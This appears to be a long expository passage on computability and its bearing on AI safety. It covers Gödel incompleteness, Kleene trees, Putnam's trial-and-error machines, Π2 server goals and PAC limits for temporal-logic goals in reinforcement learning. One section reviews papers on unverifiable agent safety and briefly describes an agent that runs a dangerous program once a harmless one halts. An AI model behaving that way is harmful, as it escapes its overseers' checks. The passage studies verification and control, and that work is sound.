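However, no sound formal system of this kind proves every true Π1 sentence, where "sound" means that it proves only true sentences. If one did, the search would eventually find a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever. This limit is a version of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931.

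Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a program q that never opens the safe, though a given sound system cannot prove this. The program searches for a proof in that system that q never opens the safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a proof existed, q would find it and open the safe, so the system would have proved something false. Since the system is sound, there is no such proof, and q searches forever without opening the safe. The program is longer than the system's proof checker by a fixed amount.

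We proved that q is safe by assuming that the system is sound. If we add "q is safe" to the system as an axiom, the new system is also sound, but there is another safe program that it cannot prove safe. Every true Π1 sentence is therefore provable in some sound system, because we can add the sentence as an axiom. But to know that this system is sound, we would already have to know that the sentence is true.

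False Π1 sentences don't have this problem. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and ordinary arithmetic can prove this with a finite calculation. So if ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true.

### Checking cases of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns a function of complex numbers, the zeta function. It states that all the function's nonreal zeros have real part 1/2. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that it is true exactly when, for every n ≥ 1,

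σ(n) ≤ H<sub>n</sub> + exp(H<sub>n</sub>) · log(H<sub>n</sub>).

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, H<sub>n</sub> is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28. H<sub>12</sub> is about 3.103, so the right side is about 3.103 + 22.27 × 1.132, or 28.32, and the inequality narrowly holds.

A program can only approximate the right side, but the sentence is still Π1. We can write it as "for all n and k, calculating the right side to k decimal places doesn't show that it is less than σ(n)", and each pair n, k requires only a finite calculation.

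Lagarias's proof needed a computer check of every n up to 5,040, because it relies on a theorem of Guy Robin that applies only from 5,041 onward. Lagarias also noted that any counterexample would have to be very large, so someone checking one n after another would have to go very far to find one. If the hypothesis were false, there would be infinitely many counterexamples, but they would be extremely sparse.

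One can skip most values of n, because the smallest counterexample, if there is one, must be superabundant. A number n is superabundant if σ(n)/n is larger than σ(m)/m for every smaller m, as is true of 12. *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* (MacArevey, 2026) shows that R(n)/n always increases with n, where R(n) is the right side of the inequality. So if n is the smallest counterexample and m is any smaller number, then σ(m)/m ≤ R(m)/m < R(n)/n < σ(n)/n, which makes n superabundant.

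Testing the hypothesis itself only requires checking an even rarer kind, the colossally abundant numbers, which maximise σ(n)/n<sup>1+ε</sup> for some ε > 0. Lagarias lists only 22 of them up to 10<sup>18</sup>. But there are infinitely many, so checking them one at a time could have refuted the hypothesis or made people more confident in it, but could never have confirmed it.

Levent Alpöge's proof settles every case at once. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as AI-written. It is too long to check by reading, but a program can check it. Before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the formal statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

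The formal statement is the one about the zeta function. Lagarias's inequality follows from it by his theorem. In *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH*, Morrison set the task of writing a formal proof of that theorem.

A certificate is only as reliable as its checker. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that newly found bugs in Lean's main checker and in others spiked briefly in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. "This checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1" is itself a Π1 sentence, so years of use without an incident don't confirm it. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof. But the proof about con-leche relies on set theory, which can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,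 so something always has to be taken on trust.

### A tree that no program can stay on

So far the difficulty has been confirming that a program is safe. But some avoidance goals can be met only by courses of action that no program can carry out.

An agent climbs a branching tree, going left (0) or right (1) on each day 0, 1, 2, …. Some branches go on forever and others end, and the agent's goal is never to step off the tree. In the early 1950s, Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree of this kind for which a program can check whether any given position is on the tree, but no program can follow an infinite path.

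One version of the construction numbers all programs from 0 and requires the agent's move on day k to differ from the output of program k on input k, if there is one. A sequence of n moves is on the tree unless, for some k < n, program k outputs the agent's day-k move within n steps when run on input k.

A program can check this by running n programs for n steps each. The tree also has an infinite path, which the agent follows if on each day k it makes the move opposite to program k's output on input k when that output is 0 or 1, and goes left otherwise. But no program can produce an infinite path. If program k did, then on input k it would output the agent's own move for day k. It would do so after finitely many steps, and the agent would then be off the tree.

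Suppose program 0 outputs 1 on input 0 after a thousand steps. An agent that goes right on day 0 can pass 999 daily checks, even though its first move already made failure certain. If it only has to pass the checks for N days, it can run the first N programs for N steps in advance and avoid their outputs. This plan depends on N, and no program can follow a single plan that works for every N.

Choosing moves at random doesn't help. Suppose a program that tosses coins had a positive probability of staying on the tree forever. By a standard result of measure theory, we could fix its first few tosses so that this probability was above 3/4. For each day, we could then calculate the probabilities of the two moves more and more accurately until we knew that one of them exceeded 1/4. At least one must exceed it, because together they exceed 3/4. That move can't be the forbidden one, because then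 the agent would fail with probability above 1/4. So we could compute a permitted move for every day without tossing coins, which is impossible. Therefore, every program, with or without coins, has probability 0 of staying on the tree forever, although some path does stay on it.

The agent can know the complete definition of the tree and still be unable to compute which branches go on forever. A branch ends exactly when, at some length, every sequence that continues it is off the tree. With an oracle for the halting problem, the agent can therefore check whether a branch ends and always take one that doesn't. The resulting path is therefore limit computable.

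The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, gives a stronger result. Every infinite computable binary tree has an infinite path that is "low", which means that the halting problem for programs that use the path as an oracle is still limit computable. A low path is itself limit computable, and it can't be used as an oracle to decide the ordinary halting problem. So the agent can stay on the tree with an oracle weaker than a halting oracle. But limit computability may not be enough to act on, because the agent has to move on day k even if its guess about the right move hasn't settled.

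### Choosing programs that have proofs

Some recent papers draw pessimistic conclusions about AI from undecidability. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents made of a language model that can run programs on a computer. Such an agent may run a harmless program and then, if that program halts, run a dangerous one. It is safe on a given input only if the harmless program never halts, so for some agents, no procedure can list all the inputs on which they are safe. If the agent's context, values and running time are bounded, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time.

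Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a system must have stopped changing its behaviour before an algorithm can certify that it will remain safe, and that such a system is no longer general.

The main reply is that these theorems are about procedures that must judge every program. A designer doesn't need such a procedure because they can choose a program from a class for which proofs exist, just as someone who needs a program that never reaches an odd number can write one that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2.

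Pérez-Acle gives a precise version of this reply. If the gatekeeper must admit certain programs, it needs a list that contains all of them and no forbidden ones. The list may also contain any other permitted programs. If a program can decide what is on the list, the gatekeeper always reaches a verdict. For example, it can admit exactly the programs that load a number and return it, since it can recognise these from their text and they obey all three rules. If a program can only confirm that something is on the list, the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs.

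Practical systems already work this way. The verifier for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a safety proof for the recipient to check.

However, the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this for tiny machines, which can all be classified exactly. A test that accepts only machines with no forbidden instruction accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A gatekeeper that used more sophisticated proofs would accept more of the safe machines.

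Melo and colleagues gave a reply of this kind in 2025, proposing to restrict AI systems to finite designs that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this lets us verify one design at a time, whereas a system that modifies itself may turn into any of infinitely many designs. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure.

But a designer can restrict the modifications too. Suppose a system can rewrite any part of itself except a fixed final step that replaces every output of 7 with 8. It can keep changing its behaviour forever, but it will never output 7. We can prove this without predicting any of the later versions, so Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion doesn't hold for every system that keeps changing.

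This only works if the final step is beyond the system's reach and 7 is what the designer wants to prevent. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that his forbidden operation is a specified event and not a model of harm. A proof that a program never opens the safe doesn't rule out other harms.

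## Putnam's trial-and-error machine: settling a question without knowing when

Normally, a program settles a question by stopping with the right answer. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what a machine could do under weaker rules. The machine receives a number, prints "yes" or "no", and can change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is correct. It doesn't have to stop, and nothing indicates which answer is the last.

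More exactly, a condition P is a trial-and-error predicate if there is a computable function f(x, t), with values 0 and 1, such that for every x:

- if x satisfies P, then f(x, t) = 1 for all large enough t
- if x doesn't satisfy P, then f(x, t) = 0 for all large enough t

Here f(x, t) is the machine's guess about x at step t. How large t has to be can depend on x.

The halting problem is the simplest uncomputable example. The machine runs a program p, guesses "no" while p is running, and switches to "yes" if p halts. For example, if p starts from 27, applies the Collatz rule repeatedly, and halts when it reaches 1, the machine guesses "no" until p reaches 1 and then switches to "yes".

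| Step | Number reached | Guess: does p halt? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | no |
| 1 | 82 | no |
| 77 | 9,232 (the highest) | no |
| 110 | 2 | no |
| 111 | 1 | yes |
| every later step | 1 | yes |

The machine changes its guess once, at step 111. If p starts from −5 instead, it goes through −14, −7, −20 and −10, returns to −5, and never reaches 1. In that case the machine always guesses "no", which is correct from the beginning. Its guesses are the same in both cases through step 110.

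*Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965), printed just before Putnam's paper in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, has the same idea. It considers algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counts a problem as solved in the limit if, after some finite point, all the guesses are correct and the same. For yes-or-no questions this is Putnam's definition. Gold also allowed numerical answers, and he applied the idea to learning a language from examples.

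### Why these are exactly the Δ2 questions

Putnam's Theorem 1 states that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly the Δ2 conditions, the ones that have both a Σ2 and a Π2 form.

Half of this follows directly from the definition. If the guesses f(x, t) settle, then x satisfies P exactly when there is an m such that f(x, n) = 1 for all n ≥ m, which is a Σ2 condition. x also satisfies P exactly when for all m there is an n ≥ m such that f(x, n) = 1, which is a Π2 condition. This second equivalence holds because guesses that equal 1 infinitely often can't settle on 0.

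For the other half, suppose P is Δ2. Because P is Σ2, there is a computable check R such that x satisfies P exactly when there is an a for which R(x, a, b) holds for all b. Because P is also Π2, its negation is Σ2, so there is a computable check S that does the same for "x doesn't satisfy P".

A number a is a yes-witness if R(x, a, b) holds for all b, and a no-witness if S(x, a, b) holds for all b. If the right answer is "yes", there is at least one yes-witness and there are no no-witnesses. If the right answer is "no", the reverse is true. A program may be unable to confirm that a number is a witness, but it can rule out a number that isn't one by finding a b for which the check fails.

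So the machine puts all the candidates in one list: 0 as a yes-witness, 0 as a no-witness, 1 as a yes-witness, 1 as a no-witness, and so on. At step t, it tries every b up to t, finds the first candidate on the list that none of them refutes, and guesses accordingly. (It always finds one, because a real witness is somewhere on the list.)

Suppose the right answer is "yes" and a is the smallest yes-witness. The 2a candidates before it on the list are all false, so the machine refutes them all within finitely many steps. The first unrefuted candidate is then the real witness, which no b can refute, so the guess stays "yes" forever. The argument for "no" is the same.

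Here is a run in which 2 is the smallest yes-witness.

| Candidate | Step of its refutation |
|---|---|
| 0 as a yes-witness | 4 |
| 0 as a no-witness | 2 |
| 1 as a yes-witness | 9 |
| 1 as a no-witness | 15 |
| 2 as a yes-witness | never |

The machine guesses "yes" up to step 8, first because of 0 and then because of 1. From step 9 to step 14 it guesses "no", and from step 15 onwards it guesses "yes". (Putnam's own machine looks for the smallest a for which it has refuted exactly one of the two claims, but the idea is the same.)

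### Guesses in place of an oracle

*Turing Projectability* (McCarthy and Shapiro, 1987) proves the theorem differently. It shows that a trial-and-error machine can answer exactly the questions that a program with a halting oracle can settle. By Post's theorem, these are the Δ2 questions.

Suppose first that we have a trial-and-error machine and a halting oracle. At each step t, we ask the oracle whether a program that searches for a later, different guess ever halts. If it doesn't, the guess at step t is final and we can stop. This happens at some t because the guesses eventually settle.

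Suppose a program settles a question by consulting the oracle, and we want to do without the oracle. At stage t, the machine runs this program for t steps. Whenever the program queries whether some q halts, the machine returns "yes" if q halts within t steps and "no" otherwise. Some of these answers are false at first, and a false answer can make the program's computation differ from the one it would carry out with the oracle. But the computation with the oracle makes only finitely many queries. Once t is larger than the running times of all the halting programs in those queries, every answer is correct. From some stage on, the output is therefore correct too.

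Logicians call this equivalence the limit lemma and credit it to Joseph Shoenfield, who published it in 1959. It means that an ordinary computer can replace a halting oracle if it is allowed to revise its answers, but only someone with the oracle knows when the answer is final.

### Limiting the number of mind changes

Putnam points out that it would be better to know in advance that the machine will change its answer at most k times. He calls P a k-trial predicate if some machine always settles on the correct answer within k changes, with the same k for every input. Halting is a 1-trial predicate. "p halts and q never does" is a 2-trial predicate, since the machine can start with "no", switch to "yes" if p halts first, and switch back if q then halts.

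P is a k-trial predicate for some k exactly when it is a Boolean combination of Σ1 conditions, meaning a combination of finitely many of them using "and", "or" and "not" (Theorem 2).

Suppose P is a combination of r Σ1 conditions. The machine searches for confirmations of all r conditions in parallel, and at each step guesses the answer by treating the unconfirmed ones as false. Each condition can go from unconfirmed to confirmed only once, so the guess changes at most r times.

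Conversely, suppose a machine starts with "no" and changes its mind at most four times. Its final answer is "yes" exactly when the number of changes is odd. Let C<sub>i</sub> be the condition that the machine changes its mind at least i times, which is Σ1 because we can confirm it by watching. Then the final answer is "yes" exactly when

(C<sub>1</sub> and not C<sub>2</sub>) or (C<sub>3</sub> and not C<sub>4</sub>).

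The same works for any k. If the machine starts with "yes" on some inputs, we can count this as one extra change at the beginning.

Yuri Ershov used this form to build a hierarchy inside Δ2, with one level for each number of mind changes. He proved that the hierarchy never collapses, as Bazhenov, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) recount in *Approximating approximate reasoning*. This means that raising the limit on mind changes always lets machines answer new questions.

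Some Δ2 questions have no fixed bound on how many times the machine changes its guess. Suppose the input is a finite list of programs and the question is whether an even number of them halt. The machine starts with "yes", since zero is even, and changes its guess each time a program halts. On a list of n programs it changes its guess at most n times, so the question is Δ2.

But no k is enough for lists of every length. Suppose a machine answers a question with at most n mind changes, starting from "yes". For each input, we can write n programs, where the ith halts exactly when the machine changes its mind at least i times. The right answer is "yes" if an even number of these programs halt, and "no" otherwise. So if k mind changes were enough for every list, they would be enough for every such question, whatever n is, but Ershov proved that no fixed k is enough for all of them.

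Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues show in *The Complexity of ODDnA* that even with a halting oracle, answering the question for n programs requires n queries if you must submit them all at once. If each query can depend on earlier replies, ten are enough for a thousand programs, because each reply can roughly halve the range of possible totals. For example, "Do at least 500 of them halt?" is itself a halting question, about a program that runs all thousand and stops when 500 of them have stopped.

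Putnam wanted Theorem 2 for a problem in logic. Mostowski had looked for a consistent formula that isn't true under any interpretation over the natural numbers whose predicates are Boolean combinations of Σ1 conditions. Putnam proved that no such formula exists in first-order logic without the identity sign, because n mind changes are always enough for a predicate with n places.

Goldfarb's *On the Arithmetical Complexity of Models*, recently accepted by the *Bulletin of Symbolic Logic*, leaves Theorem 2 unchanged but proves a similar result for logic with identity. In that logic, 2n mind changes are enough if the formula can be true in an infinite domain. Hensel and Putnam had published a proof in 1969, but Goldfarb calls their paper "nearly unreadable", and it attracted so little notice that in 2018 he himself described the question as open.

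### Knowing when the last change is past

If we always trust the machine's latest answer, we make finitely many mistakes, but as Putnam notes, we are never sure that we have stopped making them. Some answers are exceptions, such as "yes, p halts", which is final once p has halted. But no program can decide in general whether the latest answer is final.

McCarthy and Shapiro call a function g a stability measure for a machine if the machine's guess about x is always final by step g(x). If g were computable, a program could settle the question by running the machine for g(x) steps, printing the current guess and stopping. So if a question isn't computable, no machine that answers it by trial and error has a computable stability measure. For the halting problem, a stability measure would be a safe deadline for giving up on a program, and we have seen that no program can compute one.

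Even when we know a trial-and-error machine's final answer, we may be unable to compute when it will settle on that answer. McCarthy and Shapiro describe a machine whose final answer is "no" on every input. It runs another trial-and-error machine that answers some uncomputable question, guessing "yes" for a single step whenever that machine changes its answer and "no" the rest of the time. No program can compute, for every input, a step by which the first machine will have settled, because the other machine would have settled by then too, and the program could use its answer to compute the uncomputable question.

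We can also guess when the last mind change happens. The guess "the latest change so far is the last one" is eventually right and stays right, so the time of the last change is limit computable. But we don't know when this guess is final either.

The machines also need unlimited memory to settle questions that aren't computable. McCarthy and Shapiro prove that if a machine uses only a finite amount of memory on each input, the question it answers is computable. Such a machine eventually repeats a state and then loops. Its guess can't change within the loop, or it would change infinitely often, so the guess is final. On a real computer one could in principle wait for a repeated state, but as with the gatekeeper's tests, this can take far too long.

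### Acting on the current guess

In *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, Schubert recounts Gold's remark that a "thinker" who acts on its current guess will eventually be acting on correct information. How useful this is depends on the goal.

Suppose a robot earns one point at each step if its guess about the Collatz program starting from 27 is right. It earns nothing from step 0 through 110, and one point at every step after that. Over the first million steps, it averages about 0.9999 points per step. In the long run, its average matches that of a robot that knew the answer from the start.

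However, a robot that changes its mind only once may first take any number of wrong actions. On the longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts, it would be wrong more than 47 million times before that one change.

Suppose the robot has a ticket worth 10 points if the Collatz program halts and nothing if it doesn't. At step 100, a buyer offers 1 point for the ticket, and the robot has to accept or refuse at once. The program has reached 53 and is still running, so the guess is "no" and the robot sells. Eleven steps later the guess changes to "yes", which is correct and final, but the robot has 1 point instead of 10. The machine satisfied Putnam's definition, but its guess was still wrong when the robot had to decide.

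The robot would still have a problem if the buyer's offer stayed open forever and the tickets were for all sorts of programs. If it never sells, it earns nothing from tickets for programs that run forever, when it could have had a point for each. But any program that sells all of these worthless tickets must also sell some winning ones. Otherwise a sale would confirm that the program on the ticket never halts, and no program can confirm this for every program that never halts.

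A cautious robot could take irreversible actions only on guesses it knows are final. With the halting problem, this lets it act on "yes" but never on "no". With the list of programs, it can't act on either answer while any program on the list is still running, unless it has some other proof that the program never halts. This rule protects the robot from mistakes, but on some inputs it will wait forever, even though its guess has long been right.

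Irreversible actions are a problem for learning algorithms too. Many of these algorithms come with a proof that the agent's regret is small, where regret is the reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most such proofs assume the agent can recover from every mistake, and that the algorithms essentially rely on trying everything. An agent that tries the two doors described earlier may end up in the cell, unable to try anything else.

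In their model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. If the agent takes a 1% risk in each of 100 rounds, its average payoff is 0.99, but the product, which is its chance of surviving every round, is only about 37%. The agent can ask a mentor for help a limited number of times. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell then proved in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025) that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this setting also has low regret in any Markov decision process, including ones with irreversible costs.

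Asking a mentor for help works if the mentor knows something the agent doesn't, such as which door leads to the cell. The mentor could help with the ticket if it had already run the program from 27. But if the mentor is itself a program, it can't be right about every ticket, because that would require it to decide the halting problem.

### Limits inside limits

The problem of deciding whether a program p halts on every input is Π2-complete, so it isn't Δ2 and no trial-and-error machine can answer it for every p. But we can reach the right answer by putting one limit inside another.

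Let g(m, t) be "yes" if p halts within t steps on every input below m, and "no" otherwise. If m is fixed and t grows, g(m, t) settles on the right answer to whether p halts on every input below m. As m grows, these settled answers themselves settle on the right answer to the original question, whether p halts on every input. If it does, the settled answers are all "yes". If 5 is the smallest input on which p runs forever, they are "no" from m = 6 onwards.

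In 1974 Schubert studied nested limits of this kind for finding the shortest program that fits some data. One limit is enough if the data is a finite table of inputs and outputs, because a machine can always guess the shortest program that has reproduced the table so far. Two limits are enough for an endless list of a function's values, and Gold had already shown that one isn't enough in general. A program that fits the list so far may fail later, and one that hasn't yet produced some output may just be slow.

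Schubert showed that every set decidable with k nested limits lies in Δ<sub>2k</sub>, and conjectured that for k > 1 these sets don't make up all of Δ<sub>2k</sub>. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) proved the conjecture in *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy* by showing that the exact level is Δ<sub>k+1</sub>, so one limit gives Δ<sub>2</sub> and two give Δ<sub>3</sub>. The proof applies the limit lemma repeatedly, with each further limit replacing a further oracle. This is one reason it matters whether an ideal agent such as AIXI lies above Δ<sub>2</sub>.

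Merging two limits into one by letting m and t grow together gives the wrong answer for some programs. Suppose the machine gives p t steps on each input below t, and guesses "yes" if p halts on all of them. If p takes 2<sup>i</sup> steps on input i, it halts on every input, but the machine guesses "no" at t = 3 and at every later step. Giving p 2<sup>t</sup> steps would fix this case, but whatever computable schedule the machine uses, some program that halts on every input is too slow for it.

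Schubert suggested replacing the single thinker with a growing community. In our example, thinker m would work only on whether p halts on every input below m. If p first fails on input 5, thinkers 1 to 5 end up with "yes", which is wrong, and all the others are right. If p halts on every input, they all end up right. Only finitely many thinkers are wrong in the end in either case.

But an agent that has to act needs to know which thinker to follow. At any moment, a few thinkers may guess "yes" and many "no". Those who guess "no" may be right, or they may not have waited long enough. Criscuolo and colleagues point out that there is no effective way to extract a guess that is ultimately correct. If there were, the agent's own guesses would settle on the right answer, and one limit would have been enough. So whatever program the agent uses to choose among the thinkers, it will be wrong infinitely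 often about some p.

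## Answering every request forever: goals that no finite record settles

A server that must answer every request it receives has a goal much like halting on every input. For every request n there must be a time t at which the server answers n, so the goal is Π2.

Nobody can tell from the server's log so far whether it meets this goal, because the server can still go on to succeed or fail whatever the log contains. It may ignore the next request forever even after answering the first million within a second each, and a request it has ignored for ten years may still be answered tomorrow.

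The Σ2 counterpart is the goal of making a system stop failing for good. Suppose engineers are repairing a system that keeps crashing, and they want there to be a day m such that it doesn't crash on any later day n. Any crash may be the last, and the system may crash again after any number of days without a crash.

Deadlines make such goals easier to check. "Answer every request within ten seconds" is Π1, because one late answer refutes it.

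### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. In Π2 form, it is the statement that for every m there is a prime p > m such that p + 2 is also prime. Neither a longer list of twin primes nor a long stretch of numbers without any settles whether this is true.

Unlike Goldbach's conjecture, the twin prime conjecture could be false even if ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it. If it is false, there is a largest pair of twin primes, but checking larger numbers could never show that it is the largest.

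Mathematicians have proved weaker statements of the same Π2 form. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that for every m there are two primes above m that differ by at most 70,000,000. James Maynard lowered this bound to 600, and the Polymath project lowered it to 246. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) recounts these improvements and lowers the bound to 240. Within days, three companies announced smaller bounds found with AI: 212 from Axiom Math, 188 from Anthropic and 186 from OpenAI. There are 93 positive even numbers up to 186, so at least one of them is the gap between infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but the proof doesn't show which.

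The twin prime conjecture is still open. Weijie Su, who obtained the bound of 186 with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, explained why in an interview with 韩 (2026), *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*. The current method can only lower the bound to 6, even assuming a strong unproved conjecture about how primes are distributed. Going further means getting past the parity barrier, the difficulty sieve methods have in distinguishing numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. Lewulis (2026) writes in *Clusters of primes revisited* that this would take arithmetic information "well beyond our reach".

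### Recurrence and persistence

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli divided goals for infinite histories into seven classes. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this classification. Two of the classes, recurrence and persistence, are defined by a check applied to each finite beginning of a history. A recurrence goal requires infinitely many beginnings to pass the check, while a persistence goal requires all but finitely many to pass. If the check must be one that a program can carry out, the recurrence goals are exactly the Π2 goals and the persistence goals are exactly the Σ2 goals.

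The engineers have a persistence goal, with the check "no crash on the latest day". The server has a recurrence goal, though this is less obvious. A beginning passes the server's check if, at its last step, the server answers the oldest waiting request or no request is waiting. If the server answers every request, infinitely many beginnings pass. If it leaves any request unanswered forever, the first such request becomes the oldest one waiting after finitely many answers, and no later beginning passes.

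Safety goals require every beginning to pass, and guarantee goals require at least one to pass. Finitary goals are both safety and guarantee goals, so a fixed number of steps always settles them. The last two classes, obligation and reactivity, contain combinations of simpler goals. "Post the letter and never break the vase" is an obligation goal because it combines a guarantee goal with a safety goal. "If customers keep sending requests forever, keep answering forever" is a reactivity goal because it combines recurrence with persistence.

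### A server that meets its goal by design

A goal can be easy to achieve even if nobody can verify it by watching. Suppose a round-robin server, which gives its clients turns in a fixed order, serves five clients forever. On each turn, it answers that client's oldest waiting request, if there is one, in at most two seconds.

Each client's turns start at most ten seconds apart. If a new request is behind three older ones from the same client, the server answers it on the client's fourth turn after it arrives, which starts within 40 seconds and ends within 42. The same calculation works for any number of older requests, so the server answers every request.

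This server's log is as inconclusive as any other, but the proof works because it is about the code. The response rule is Π2-complete, and Pérez-Acle showed that no program can confirm every case of compliance, but the designer needs only one server that provably complies.

The order of service matters, though. A server that always answers the newest request first does just as much work, but an old request can wait forever if new ones arrive as fast as the server can answer them.

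A server can meet this goal and still be bad. Suppose two requests arrive every second, and the server answers one per second in order of arrival. Request n arrives at about second n/2 and the server answers it at about second n, so it waits about n/2 seconds. Request 1,000,000 waits almost six days, and the waits keep growing without limit. The server still meets the goal, because it eventually answers every request.

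Engineers can also achieve a persistence goal by design. Suppose a system has twenty faults, every crash comes from one of them, and after each crash the engineers remove the fault that caused it without adding new ones. Then the system crashes at most twenty times. The engineers may never know which crash was the last, because some of the faults may never cause a crash.

These proofs depend on their assumptions. If repairs can introduce new faults, the crashes may never end. If a client can ask the round-robin server to run any program until it halts, a single turn may last forever. The server can keep serving the other clients by interrupting each program after two seconds and resuming it on its next turn, but it still can't answer a request whose program never halts.

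### Goals in temporal logic

The designer of the round-robin server knew how it worked. A reinforcement-learning agent has to find out from experience what its actions do. Researchers often write goals for such agents in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking programs. An LTL formula combines statements about a single step with "and", "or", "not" and four temporal operators:

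- X a: a holds at the next step.
- F a: a holds now or at some later step.
- G a: a holds now and at every later step.
- a U b: b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before that.

The table gives a formula for each main class. The pole, the car and the pendulum are standard test problems that Yang and colleagues restate in LTL.

| Formula | Meaning | Class |
|---|---|---|
| a and X a | a holds for the first two steps | finitary |
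| F goal | the car reaches the goal at some time | guarantee (Σ1) |
| G up | the pole always stays up | safety (Π1) |
| G F water | the robot waters the plants again and again | recurrence (Π2) |
| F G up | the pendulum eventually stays up for good | persistence (Σ2) |

The order of the operators matters, as it does with quantifiers. G F up would let the pendulum fall infinitely often, as long as it always came back up.

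A common standard for learning is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The agent tries actions in its environment for N steps and then outputs a policy, which must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. N can depend on the goal, ε, δ, and the number of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. The user can therefore calculate N before the agent starts, and knows when to stop.

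### Two environments that look the same

Yang and colleagues prove that most LTL goals can't meet this standard, using two nearly identical environments. In the simplest version, an agent starts in room g, and its goal is to reach room h. It has two actions, which we can picture as a red button and a blue button. In the first environment, each press of the red button moves the agent to h with probability p, and each press of the blue button moves it to another room, q, with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped. The agent can't leave h or q, but during training it can return to g at any time.

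However small p is, an agent that always presses the right button reaches h with probability 1, and one that always presses the wrong button reaches q with probability 1, because it can keep pressing. But until a press moves the agent, the two environments look the same. If p is one in a million and the agent practises with 1,000 presses, there is a 99.9% chance that it never leaves g.

In that case it can only guess. Suppose the policy it outputs has probability x of leaving g by the red button. Then it reaches h with probability x in the first environment and 1 − x in the second, so it can't be close to 1 in both. From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

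N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 samples if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be as small as we like and the agent doesn't know it, no N is large enough for every environment.

The same pair of environments works for the goal of never entering q, so even the simplest reaching and avoiding goals fail the PAC standard. Both goals have a best policy that is a one-line program ("always press red" or "always press blue"), but the agent can't be sure of learning which of the two is best within any number of steps fixed in advance.

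The general theorem is that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. For any other goal, there is an infinite sequence with no finite prefix that settles whether the goal is met. For example, a robot that waters the plants at every step meets the goal of watering them again and again forever, but at any step it could stop watering for good. Yang and colleagues build the two environments so that the agent sees watered plants in g and h and dry ones in q. Meeting the goal then means reaching h, so the agent has the same problem as before.

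Finitary goals avoid the problem because rare events hardly matter over a short time. If the agent has to reach h within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds with probability about 0.0001, so pressing the wrong button is almost as good. With unlimited time, the best policy is certain to succeed and pressing the wrong button is certain to fail, even when the difference between the buttons is too small to notice in training.

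Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms for LTL goals. In the two-button environment, they used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often each algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, this proportion rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but reaching 0.9 took more samples when p was smaller. A second environment, adapted from an earlier case study, gave similar results. These experiments illustrate the theorem more than they test it, since the first environment comes from the proof. The algorithms succeeded every time they had enough samples, but a user can't tell from the data how many are enough.

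Extra knowledge can solve this. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 4,600 presses of one button are enough for a 99% chance of seeing where it leads. But the agent can't get this knowledge from experience alone, because a rarer transition may not have happened yet. Another option is an algorithm that reports the best ε it can guarantee in the time available, but Yang and colleagues point out that this ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

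### Goals whose distant future hardly matters

Some goals with infinite horizons are PAC-learnable, but they give each infinite history a numerical score instead of a yes or no. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) study such objectives in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two histories that agree on the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, because the agent can ignore everything after step H and solve a problem of finite length.

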